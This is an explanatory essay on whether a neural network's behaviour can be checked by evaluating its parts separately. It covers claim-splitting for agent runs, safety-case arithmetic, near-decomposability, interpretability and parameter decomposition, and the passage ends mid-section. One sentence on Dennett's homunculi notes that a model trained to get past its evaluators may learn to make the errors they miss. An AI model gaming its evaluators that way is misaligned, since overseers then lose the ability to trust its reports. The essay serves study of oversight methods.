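# Checking a learned system part by part: how a neural network's behaviour can be divided among separate evaluators

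## What it takes to check a whole through its parts

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. In part-by-part checking, evaluators divide such a system's internal machinery, modules or output into pieces, judge each piece separately, and use the verdicts to draw a conclusion about the whole. They do this because the whole is often too large or too hard for any available person, program or other AI model to judge, while the pieces are not.

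An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could take up to 100 steps on an office task and up to 500 on a software task. The result of such a run depends on a long chain of decisions and tool calls, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The agent's average success rate doesn't show whether a particular run went well. A reviewer who could not follow all 500 steps might still be able to check whether one repaired function now gives the right answer.

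### What a neural network consists of

Most current AI systems are neural networks, where the problem of size is worse. A neural network is a very long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. In a language model, the inputs represent text and the outputs are probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The **parameters**, or weights, are the numbers in the calculation that stay fixed while the network runs. Training sets them through repeated small adjustments that improve the outputs on the training data. Large language models have billions of parameters. A person reading one per second would need almost 32 years to read the first billion, and would learn little because a single parameter seldom means anything by itself.

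**Activations** are the intermediate results that a network computes between an input and its output, so they change with every input. The network computes in stages called layers, each of which works on the activations from the layer before. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer contains many **attention heads** that work side by side. At each word, an attention head computes how relevant the earlier words are and brings in information from them, weighted by that relevance. In "The tenant called because she had lost the key", a head might carry information about "tenant" to the position of "she".

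Researchers often use **ablation** to find out what a head or any other part contributes. They remove or neutralise the part, commonly by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, then run the network again to see how its output changes. If the model correctly identified who "she" referred to before the ablation but not afterwards, the head contributed to that ability.

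### Four elements and three conditions

Any part-by-part check has four elements. The whole-system property is what one wants to know about the complete system, such as how accurate it is or whether it ever takes a forbidden action. A part is any piece of the system checked separately. A local evaluator is the person, program or model that judges one part without judging the whole. The composition rule is the inference from the verdicts on the parts to a verdict on the whole.

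One of King and colleagues' examples has all four elements. A user asks a coding agent to repair a function that computes averages but skips the last number, so that the average of 1, 2 and 3 comes out as 1.5. The whole-system property is that the agent accomplished this task. A language model splits that claim into two parts: the agent fixed the bug, and it introduced no new defects. It then restates the first part more concretely, as the claim that the loop handles every intended item exactly once. A language model also serves as the local evaluator. It receives each claim in a separate query, with evidence from the record of the run, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The composition rule is that the agent accomplished the task if and only if all the claims are true.

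The inference from parts to whole is good only if three conditions hold.

Coverage requires that the checked parts include everything that bears on the whole-system property. King and colleagues instruct their model to produce sub-claims that are "individually necessary and jointly sufficient". Three language models then judged whether the sub-claims together implied the claim above them, and found gaps even with this instruction. On software tasks, the implication held in 92 to 99% of the checks, depending on the judge, when GPT-5.6 Sol made the division, and in 67 to 82% when the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B made it.

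The local verdicts must also be correct. An agent in the same study opened a customer-support case with a status that the system did not allow. The system rejected it, and the agent corrected the status and finished the job. The local evaluator received evidence of the violation but not of the correction, so it gave the claim that the agent had followed policy a probability of 10%. The estimate for the whole run fell to 8%, even though the run had succeeded. The evaluator's judgement was reasonable given that evidence, so the remedy here would be better evidence more than a better evaluator.

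Finally, the composition rule must be valid, meaning that true verdicts on the parts must support the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how easily a premise can be left unstated. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In their hypothetical example, a developer wants to show that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI model offline within seven days. The developer claims that monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the shutdown takes one more. These times add up to seven days, but the conclusion follows only if each activity starts as soon as the one before it ends. Barrett and colleagues write this premise down as a "side-claim" so that a reviewer can challenge it directly.

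Some properties of a whole cannot be established by checking its parts, even with a side-claim of this sort. An inspector could confirm that every logic gate in a computer works correctly and learn nothing about whether the program running on it is malicious.

### A contract summary in which every sentence is true

Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to summarise a forty-page lease for a coffee machine. The assistant writes three sentences: the lease runs for 36 months, the payment is €400 a month, and the customer may end the lease early with 30 days' written notice. A checker compares each sentence with the contract and finds it true. But the summary leaves out a clause near the end, under which a customer who leaves early owes all the remaining payments at once. The owner signs, believing that leaving after a year would cost one more month's rent, when it would cost the 24 remaining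 payments, or €9,600.

The coverage condition failed. The owner needed a summary that gave her a correct idea of her obligations, and the charge for leaving early is relevant to those. But the parts being checked were the summary's sentences, and none of them mentions the charge. An omitted fact, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) puts it, "leaves no output span to verify". All three local verdicts were right, and a more capable checker would have returned the same three.

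The obvious repair is to divide the contract as well as the summary. *OmitEHR* (2026) does this for hospital records: for each sentence in a patient's notes, it estimates whether a clinician would include the content in a summary, and whether the summary being checked covers it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* instead changes one fact in the source and measures how much a language model's probability for the same summary shifts. If the probability hardly moves, the summary probably does not depend on that fact. On 80 matched pairs of covered and omitted facts, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful for deciding where to look, but it falls well short of a guarantee. Telling the writer to be complete is not dependable either. When *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) told five models explaining events in motor races to state every fact that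 the data supported, the average share of relevant facts they covered fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

Dividing the source also means that somebody must decide which clauses matter. This requires a judgement about the whole contract and its reader, which is the kind of judgement the division was meant to avoid.

Small changes to the example make the other conditions fail. Suppose one sentence says, "The payment is €400 a month and includes repairs." The amount is right but the part about repairs is wrong, and a checker who gives one verdict per sentence may still pass it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) warns of such hidden errors and applies a stricter rule, under which a sentence passes only if every claim in it passes.

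The composition rule can fail even when each statement is true and nothing is missing. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes by having a model retell the same events in a different order. In one example, a man was violent before the breakup and before his partner went out with someone else, but the altered order makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence. A checker that used GPT-4o mini to verify facts one at a time scored 50.5 out of 100 at telling honest summaries from altered ones, where guessing would score 50. The same model scored 64.2 when it judged each text whole. Newer models would surely do better on whole texts, but even a stronger model can't detect a false order if the check ignores the order of events.

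A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is copied from the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examined summaries made this way, and one of them could wrongly lead readers to think that a group of football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

Zheng and colleagues improved on existing fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events. This could be seen as a repair of coverage, with order as the missing part, so the line between the two conditions depends somewhat on what counts as a part. It matters more that someone states the rule and asks what it leaves out. For text, this work has hardly begun. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered under which splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves truth.

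### How small doubts add up

Suppose now that coverage is complete and that the whole is sound exactly when every part is sound. If each of the *n* parts is sound with probability *p* < 1, how likely is the whole to be sound?

If each of *n* parts is sound with probability *p* and the parts fail independently, then all of them are sound with probability *pⁿ*, by the product rule. Without independence, the union bound still limits the chance that at least one part fails to the sum of the separate chances, *n*(1 − *p*). Since the whole fails only if at least one part fails, it is sound with probability at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*).

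| Parts, each 99% likely to be sound | Whole, if failures are independent | Whole, guaranteed under any dependence | Needed per part for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | at least 90% | about 99.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | at least 0% | about 99.95% |

When each of 100 parts is sound 99% of the time, the union bound guarantees only that the whole is sound with probability at least zero, which is true of any system. The 99% figure alone can't give a tighter bound, because the result depends on how the failures overlap. If each part fails in a different hundredth of all cases, some part fails every time and the whole is never sound, whereas if all the parts fail in the same hundredth, the whole is sound 99% of the time. Partial overlap can give any rate in between.

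Both rules have been used in safety engineering. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommended the product for independent claims and described the sum of doubts, which is the union bound, as sound but often highly conservative. Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the seven-day shutdown argument, which has seven components, counting the side-claims. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, and some doubt about the side-claims, the product was about 20% and the union bound fell below zero. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. The union bound does not require independence, as King and colleagues' derivation shows, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both rules.

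Under this arithmetic, each additional uncertain claim lowers confidence in the whole, so a more thorough argument looks weaker than a sketchy one. When two claims overlap, the product rule also counts the doubt they share twice. Both rules apply only where the whole needs every part. Where parts back each other up, as two independent alarms do, adding one raises confidence.

King and colleagues compared several composition rules on the same sets of claims, using 192 agent runs on office tasks. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The error was 0.13 for the product of the parts' scores, 0.22 for the union bound, 0.28 for the lowest score, and 0.51 for the average. Averaging does badly because high scores on other parts can hide the failure of an essential one.

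King and colleagues also tested whether judging the claims separately reduced error. On a development set of 495 runs, a model that reasoned about the parts and then gave one score for the whole had an error of 0.38. When it was shown a finished division into claims before giving one score, the error was 0.35. Scoring each claim separately and multiplying the scores reduced the error to 0.10. Part of this gain may come simply from multiplication lowering the scores, since the single scores were far too confident. But after the researchers rescaled every method's scores using labelled runs, separate scoring still had the smallest error on all three of their main benchmarks, though the gap between it and the single scores was narrower. Separate scoring was no better at ranking good runs above bad ones, and on the development set it did slightly worse than the model that gave one score without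 a written division.

### Three kinds of part

The condition that is hardest to meet depends on what sort of part one checks.

Pieces of an output or a task, such as sentences, steps of reasoning or the criteria in a grading rubric, are easy to find and read. Claim-by-claim checking uses such pieces. Their weakness is that the output contains only what its writer put there, and its meaning depends partly on how the pieces are arranged.

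The components of a larger system might be a language model, a filter that screens its answers, and the software that carries out the model's commands. Engineers chose the boundaries between them, so the parts are usually clear. The difficulty lies at the interfaces, the channels through which one component affects another. A component that passed every test alone may receive inputs from other components that no tester tried. Components may also fail together for a common reason, in which case the product rule is misleading. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown in their example may all depend on one team and one budget.

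Engineers divide neural networks into layers and attention heads so that they can build and train them, rather than to make them easier to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing guarantees that these divisions match the units in which a network computes; one computation may run across several layers. If the division is wrong, every description of a part can be accurate while the collection explains nothing about the network's overall behaviour. Much therefore depends on whether a trained network is near-decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly with one another but only weakly with components in other parts.

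## When a complex whole can be understood through its parts

Scientists routinely study an organism or an economy by examining its parts separately, although the parts affect one another. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) argued that this works when a system is near-decomposable, because an observer can then treat each subsystem almost as if it stood alone.

### Heat in a building

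Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature.

Suppose there are two rooms with two equal cubicles each. The cubicles in the first room start at 10 and 20 degrees, and those in the second at 24 and 30. If *x* is the list of the four temperatures, they change according to

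d*x*/d*t* = (*D* + *εC*)*x*

Here *D* is a matrix, or table of numbers, that holds the rates of heat flow inside the rooms. It is block-diagonal, which means that when the cubicles of each room are listed together, its nonzero entries form one square block per room. Every entry linking different rooms is zero. The matrix *C* holds the pattern of flow between rooms, and *ε* is a small number that makes this flow weak.

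Suppose a one-degree difference between two cubicles in a room brings each one's temperature towards the other's at one degree an hour, and heat passes between the rooms at a fiftieth of that rate. After three hours, both cubicles in the first room are at about 15.3 degrees and both in the second are at about 26.7. They would have settled at 15 and 27 if the rooms had been fully sealed. After ten days, all four are at about 21.

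Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved in 1961 that each subsystem in a system of this form behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. In this example, the aggregate is their average temperature. An inspector predicting the first room's temperature three hours ahead can ignore the second room and be wrong by 0.3 degrees. To predict next week's temperature, the inspector needs to know about the second room, but one thermometer there is enough. A local evaluator of a near-decomposable system could likewise work from the part itself and a short summary of everything else.

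The inspector can ignore the second room only for a limited time. By the tenth day, ignoring it would produce an error of 6 degrees. How weak the coupling must be therefore depends on how long the system runs and how exact the answer must be.

The result also assumes that the strength of the coupling stays fixed. Suppose the owner installs sprinklers that flood every room when any one cubicle reaches 60 degrees. On ordinary days the rooms affect each other as weakly as before, so measurements taken on those days would miss the strong coupling that occurs when a cubicle gets that hot. Measurements of how separable trained networks are have the same limitation if they average over ordinary inputs.

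Simon acknowledged that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he expected to find many in nature and explained why with a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then combines those. The other doesn't use subassemblies, so his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the telephone rings, and he needs thousands of times as long to complete one. Simon argued that evolution likewise reaches complex forms much faster when it can build on stable intermediate forms.

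Neural networks don't form this way. Training adjusts all the parameters together, and a half-trained network doesn't lose its progress if it has no self-contained parts. Simon's reason for expecting separable parts in organisms therefore doesn't apply to networks, although they might have separable parts for some other reason.

### Properties that simply add up

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), gives four conditions that a property of the whole must meet to be a mere aggregate of the parts' properties, so that the organisation of the parts makes no difference to it. The table shows whether mass and a neural network's accuracy meet these conditions.

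| Condition | Mass of a pile of bricks | Accuracy, taking the network's layers as parts | Accuracy, taking the test questions as parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement: parts can trade places with each other or with equivalents | Holds | Fails: a layer trained for one position may not work in another | Holds |
| Scaling: adding or removing parts changes only the amount, by a constant rule | Holds | Fails: removing a layer may cost almost nothing or ruin every answer | Holds |
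| Regrouping: one can combine the parts into groups first, in any way | Holds | Fails: half the layers give no answers, so they have no accuracy to combine | Holds, if each group counts according to its size |
| No interaction: parts neither help nor hinder each other | Holds | Fails: one layer may make up for damage to another | Holds, if the network starts afresh on each question |

Mass is the only property in Wimsatt's table of examples that he counts as truly aggregative. Even volume isn't aggregative, because salt and water take up less room together than apart. Mass qualifies only at everyday precision, because a helium nucleus has about 0.8% less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately. The difference leaves as energy when they join.

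As the last two columns show, the same property of the same network can be an aggregate under one division and not under another. Wimsatt thought this was probably the most common situation. The property of never taking a forbidden action is also an aggregate when the parts are the network's possible inputs, since a network has this property exactly when it takes no forbidden action on each input. The composition rule is then trivially valid, and the only difficulty is covering every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of twenty words.

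Properties can also look aggregative because nobody has varied the right conditions. Wimsatt's example is a chain of ideal amplifiers, whose total amplification is the product of the individual amplifications in any order. But real amplifiers have a maximum output. Suppose one stage multiplies a signal by ten but can't put out more than 5 volts, and another divides it by ten. A 1-volt signal comes out at 0.5 volts if it goes through the multiplying stage first, and at 1 volt if it goes through the dividing stage first. Someone who had tried only weak signals would have concluded that order doesn't matter.

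Wimsatt borrowed the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between three kinds of system. In an aggregate system, the whole is a statistic of its parts, such as their sum or average. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, how the parts are connected matters, but one can still learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what counts as a part. Engineers who assemble software from modules intend it to be a composed system, but a trained network looks more like an evolved one because its layers adapted to each other throughout training.

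A property that depends on how parts are organised can still be fully explained. A resistor, a capacitor and an inductor, connected in a loop to a voltage source, can make an electrical oscillator, though none of them oscillates alone. An engineer can calculate the frequency from the components and the wiring. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) calls such properties emergent and considers emergence compatible with explaining a whole from its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that the behaviour of living things is more than the sum of their elements' influences.

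### Dividing an ability into simpler abilities

Scientists explain many abilities that are not aggregates by analysing them into simpler abilities and a "program" that organises these, as Cummins described for biology and psychology in *Functional analysis* (1975). For example, an assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to the ability being explained. In an explanation of how the body transports oxygen and food, the heart's function is to pump. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise plays no role in that explanation.

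Cummins argued that such an analysis is most illuminating when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and very different in kind, so that it takes a sophisticated program to produce the whole's ability from theirs. One example is explaining how a machine that stores ones and zeros can solve logic problems. But the more the whole's ability depends on the program, the less one learns by confirming that the parts function. A part can also perform its function and still cause harm through some other effect. Confirming that an attention head finds the right noun for "she" doesn't show what else the head does.

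The philosopher Daniel Dennett used functional analysis to explain the mind without relying on a little man in the head who watches a screen, since we would still have to explain how the little man sees. In a 1978 passage quoted in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he describes an AI programmer who divides a task such as understanding questions in English among "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", then replaces each of these homunculi, or little men, with a committee of stupider ones. At the bottom are homunculi that need only do something like picking the larger of two numbers, which a simple machine can do. This avoids an endless regress because each level requires less intelligence than the one above it. William Lycan, who developed this view further, argued that the levels continue down through biology, with no single point where function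 stops and mere structure begins.

Simpler evaluators can divide up a system's behaviour in the same way. To multiply 47 by 36, one person can work out 47 × 6 = 282, another 47 × 30 = 1,410, and a third can add these to get 1,692. None of them needs to be able to do the whole calculation. Three other people of the same ability could check the working line by line, and the answer is right if every line is right.

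But this check relies on a proof that long multiplication gives the right product. Dennett's programmer has a comparable advantage because she understands the task well enough to draw the flow chart and can test the finished machine by asking it questions. A supervisor who divides "Is this 200-page plan safe?" among weaker evaluators may have no proof that the smaller questions settle the large one, and she can't compare the combined verdict with the truth, because that is what she is trying to find out.

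Dennett's homunculi also do the machine's work, while evaluators only judge it. A homunculus's mistakes make the machine perform worse, which its designer can notice, but an evaluator's mistakes leave the machine's performance unchanged and only make people's opinion of it less accurate. This matters most when training has rewarded the machine for getting past its evaluators, because it may then have learned to make the errors they miss.

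Dennett himself came to doubt that brains have such a tidy hierarchy. He suggested that evolution gets flexibility from large amounts of activity that has no function at first and later plays different small roles on different occasions. If trained networks are like this, many of their parts have no single job that an evaluator could check them against.

### Finding the parts that do the work

Cummins's analysis can remain abstract, like a circuit diagram that doesn't specify what each component is made of. But checking a part requires knowing where it is. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how biologists locate parts through decomposition, which divides what a system does into sub-functions, and localisation, which assigns each sub-function to the piece of the system that carries it out.

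Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do the same for neural networks by finding the mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) follows Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that the more extensively an AI system supports localisation, the more interpretable it is in this sense.

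Both steps begin as guesses that can be wrong. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner discovered that juice pressed from yeast ferments sugar without living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Biochemists later found about a dozen enzymes working in sequence. An early reaction uses up a substance that the last reaction restores, so someone who studied the early enzymes alone would see fermentation stall and might not know why.

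Carl Craver proposed a test, known as mutual manipulability, for whether a piece belongs to a mechanism. Changing the piece must change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does must change what happens in the piece. For example, ablating the attention head that connects "she" with "the tenant" should make the model unable to identify who "she" is, and giving the model a sentence without pronouns should change the head's activity. The second requirement excludes background conditions. Stopping a person's heart ends their ability to recall a word, but recalling a word hardly affects the heart, so the heart is not part of the mechanism of recall.

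Some philosophers object that nobody can change what a whole does without changing some of its parts, so an experiment that intervenes on the whole can never isolate its effect on a part. A more practical difficulty is that checking a system may require covering parts that Craver's test excludes. An explanation of recall can leave out the heart, but a guarantee that someone will be able to recall a word tomorrow has to include it.

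Philosophers who write about mechanistic interpretability disagree about whether a network has one correct division into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that the search for one rests on an unexamined assumption. In the life sciences, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is a single step at one level and the work of many ion channels at the level below, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would choose the division that best supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that each model contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it has learned. On their view,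 a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one step by step.

Even if a unique explanation exists, current methods often don't identify it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports finding several circuits, or subnetworks, that could each reproduce the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case where two research teams gave seemingly valid but incompatible accounts of how a model solved an algorithmic task.

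A checker needs a division that covers everything relevant, even if other divisions are possible. If two circuits can each produce a behaviour and neither contains the other, parts outside the first circuit can also help produce it. An evaluator who found the first circuit harmless, or removed it, could not conclude that the behaviour was gone.

### Made of parts, explained by parts, checked through parts

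Three claims about a system and its parts are easy to confuse. The claim about composition is that the whole consists only of its parts and their arrangement. The claim about explanation is that people can explain the whole's behaviour from its parts. The claim about checking is that people can establish a property of the whole system by combining separate verdicts on the parts. People who accept the first claim can easily assume the third.

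The claim about composition is hardly in doubt for neural networks, since the parameters, architecture and input completely determine the network's calculation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network exactly and still not understand it. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people could come to understand how networks generalise. If it is false, they consider mechanistic interpretability intractable. Simon had already allowed for accepting the claim about composition while doubting that the whole can be explained in practice through its parts, writing that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

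Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence shows how a whole can be determined by its parts even when checking the parts separately doesn't reveal how the whole behaves. A feature of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, but the only way to derive it is to simulate them step by step. A standard example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

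A child could check whether any one cell has followed this rule, but confirming that every cell has done so doesn't show when, or whether, a pattern will settle. The R-pentomino, a pattern of only five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, and the way to find this out is to run it. Running the game tests the whole rather than the parts, and it answers the question for only one starting pattern. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever turn into the second.

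Part-by-part checking still works for some properties of the same game. Under the rule for a single cell, a dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead, so from any starting pattern the living region can spread by at most one cell in each direction per step. Weak emergence therefore rules out part-by-part checking only for particular properties of a system, and one has to consider each property separately.

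### Whether good parts make a good whole

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (AI alignment), argues that the properties people most want from AI don't carry over from parts to wholes. He understands how a transistor works, how to build a processor from transistors, how to program the processor, and how to train a neural network on it. He understands every piece and every connection, but not what happens inside the trained network, so he concludes that interpretability is not composable.

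He makes the same argument about being a mere tool. A transistor has no goals and no model of its user, but if an AI system that has both is possible, somebody could build it out of transistors.

Wentworth allows an exception on alignment. Very capable and well-intentioned agents might foresee what their organisation as a whole will do and steer it well, but people or AI models who can't see the whole organisation could not. The example of the inspector who checks every logic gate and misses the malicious program comes from this part of his argument.

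Wentworth criticizes plans to have ten thousand researchers each interpret one small circuit of a network, or to cut a hard task into pieces small enough for weak overseers. He argues that the more pieces there are, the more depends on how they combine, and that these plans leave the problem of combining them unsolved.

The transistor example refutes the general rule that interpretable parts make an interpretable whole, but it doesn't show that every division will fail. Transistors are an especially poor choice of part because what a transistor does is so far removed from what a language model does. A system of five modules, each with a recognisable job, might be understandable through its parts.

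Others have replied that if parts affect one another only through narrow, well-understood channels, even a large collection of them may be safe from serious misbehaviour that arises only from their combination. Computer hardware supports this. In one long-used family of chips, a gate sends a 0 as at most 0.4 volts, but has to accept anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. Interference of up to 0.4 volts on the wire therefore disappears at the next gate instead of building up across thousands of them. Rules like this let engineers test a processor module by module and conclude that it carries out its instructions correctly.

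They still can't conclude that the program is harmless, because the rules about voltages don't limit what a program may do. Wentworth and his critics can both be right about this case, because an interface lets people work out a property of the whole from its parts if the designers built that property into the interface, but it doesn't help with other properties.

The layers of a neural network have no such rules between them. They exchange long lists of numbers, and nobody has specified which values are acceptable or what each should mean. Gauderis and colleagues try to supply something similar after training. They require each component's explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component computes, within a chosen tolerance, and argue that combining such explanations recovers the behaviour of the whole network.

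If the explanation of every component is exact, together they explain the whole exactly. If the explanations are only approximate, the error in the whole depends on how later components change earlier errors. Suppose ten components work in sequence, and the explanation of each is off by at most one unit. If every component can double a difference in its input, the error at the end may reach 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units. If every component halves such differences, the error at the end stays below 2 units. Logic gates are designed to suppress small errors, but training gives no general guarantee that a network's layers will do so.

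When the parts are people or language models working on pieces of a task, the interface between them is usually ordinary language. Optimists about dividing hard questions this way tend to think language is a good interface, because workers can pass each other results that both can read. Critics call it leaky and lossy. The summary of the coffee-machine lease gives the critics some support, because its reader understood every sentence and still misunderstood what she owed.

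## Finding parts inside a network

Checking a trained network part by part requires first finding parts whose functions an evaluator could describe. Layers, attention heads and neurons are the obvious candidates because engineers build networks from them. A neuron computes one activation by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and then usually applying a simple step, such as replacing negative values with zero.

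### Why neurons, heads and layers make poor parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations. One cause of this sharing is **superposition**, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own pattern across several neurons.

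In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues built a toy network that shows how a few neurons can represent a larger number of inputs. The network receives five numbers and has to output the same five, but must pass them through only two neurons. If few of the numbers are nonzero at once, it can learn to represent each input as an arrow pointing to a different corner of a regular pentagon, with the two neurons' values as coordinates.

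Suppose each arrow is 1.2 units long. When only the first input is on, with a value of 1, the neurons hold the first arrow. The network computes each output by taking the dot product of the neurons' values with that output's arrow, subtracting 0.45, and replacing a negative result with zero. The first output is 1.2 × 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.99, close to the correct value of 1, and the other four are correctly zero. But if the first and third inputs are both on, their arrows partly cancel, and the network outputs zero for both of them and 0.44 for the second input, which was off. Because of such errors, superposition works only when the things represented seldom occur together.

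An evaluator examining one of these neurons would find that it responds to several different inputs, so no description of a single job would fit it.

Attention heads have a similar problem, because one computation can run across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with six heads in each layer. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the word just before the current one, and a researcher might label it the previous-word head. The weights behind this behaviour are spread across several heads in that layer, so checking only the labelled head would cover only part of the mechanism. Removing the contribution of one pair of weight pieces eliminated attention to recent words in every head that had shown much of it.

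Whole layers are too coarse, and the boundaries between them may be the wrong places to divide a network. Braun and colleagues suggest that a network could store one fact, such as that the sky is blue, in neurons spread over several layers, each of which would also hold fragments of many other facts.

### Dictionaries of activations

One response is to look for patterns of activation instead of single neurons. In **sparse dictionary learning**, researchers train a second, small network to express each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. For the toy network, the dictionary would hold the five arrows. People or language models then label each pattern by reading the texts that activate it.

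A **transcoder** applies the same idea to a computation. It usually replaces an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately. The transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues credit these methods with major advances in understanding what networks represent, but point to two faults. The first is feature splitting, in which training with a larger dictionary may replace a general pattern for opening brackets with separate ones for brackets in code, equations and web pages, even if the original network handles them all with the same weights. In the extreme case, the dictionary holds one pattern for every training example. When the researchers compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units, 57% of the smaller one's units had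 more than one close match in the larger.

The other fault is that a transcoder has a different form from the network it replaces, so it can compute the same outputs in a different way. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in their model with transcoders trained to work from one another's imperfect outputs. The best of these raised the model's prediction error by only 0.32, from 2.71. But when each transcoder received the original network's exact activations, which should have made accurate outputs easier to produce, the error rose by 1.6 to 2.2. The transcoders had learned to correct for one another's mistakes, a function the original MLPs did not need. An evaluator could therefore describe every unit of such a transcoder correctly and still be wrong about the network.

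These criticisms come from the developers of a rival method. Researchers more often train transcoders one layer at a time. Transcoders trained this way did better in the same tests, but inserting all four at once still raised the error by at least 0.56.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It treats all of a network's weights as one list of numbers and writes this list as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. A weight of 5 might be the sum of 2 from one component and 3 from another. Since a component can have nonzero values anywhere in the list, it can span neurons, heads and layers.

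There are infinitely many ways to write a list of weights as a sum, so APD looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. For each input, it uses the slope of the output to estimate how much each component contributes. It then adds up the components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves. On the pentagon network, this recovered five components, one for each input.

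APD needed too many computing resources for anything much larger. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out that each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and that the user has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Slopes can also be misleading. If a component has already pushed some value to its maximum, a slightly weaker push changes nothing, so the slope is zero even though removing the component could change the output a great deal.

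Their method, SPD, appeared in June 2025 and divides each weight matrix separately. It writes a matrix *W* as a sum of *C* rank-one pieces:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *U*_C*V*_Cᵀ

Each *U* and each *V* is a list of numbers, and the piece *UV*ᵀ is the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *Uᵢ* × *Vⱼ*. Given activations *x*, the piece multiplies *U* by the dot product of *V* and *x* and adds the result to the matrix's output. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, storing a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million.

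The matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations in superposition. Some computations need several pieces. Turning a clock hand by 45 degrees takes two, because the turned hand can point in any direction, while the output of a single piece always lies along one line. Researchers can group pieces that tend to matter on the same inputs.

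The 2025 paper tested SPD only on toy networks. Later that year, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied it to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using two sentences about which sport Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two of the resulting directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the altered weights seem to hold the link from Woods to golf but not the reverse.

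### Which pieces matter on which input

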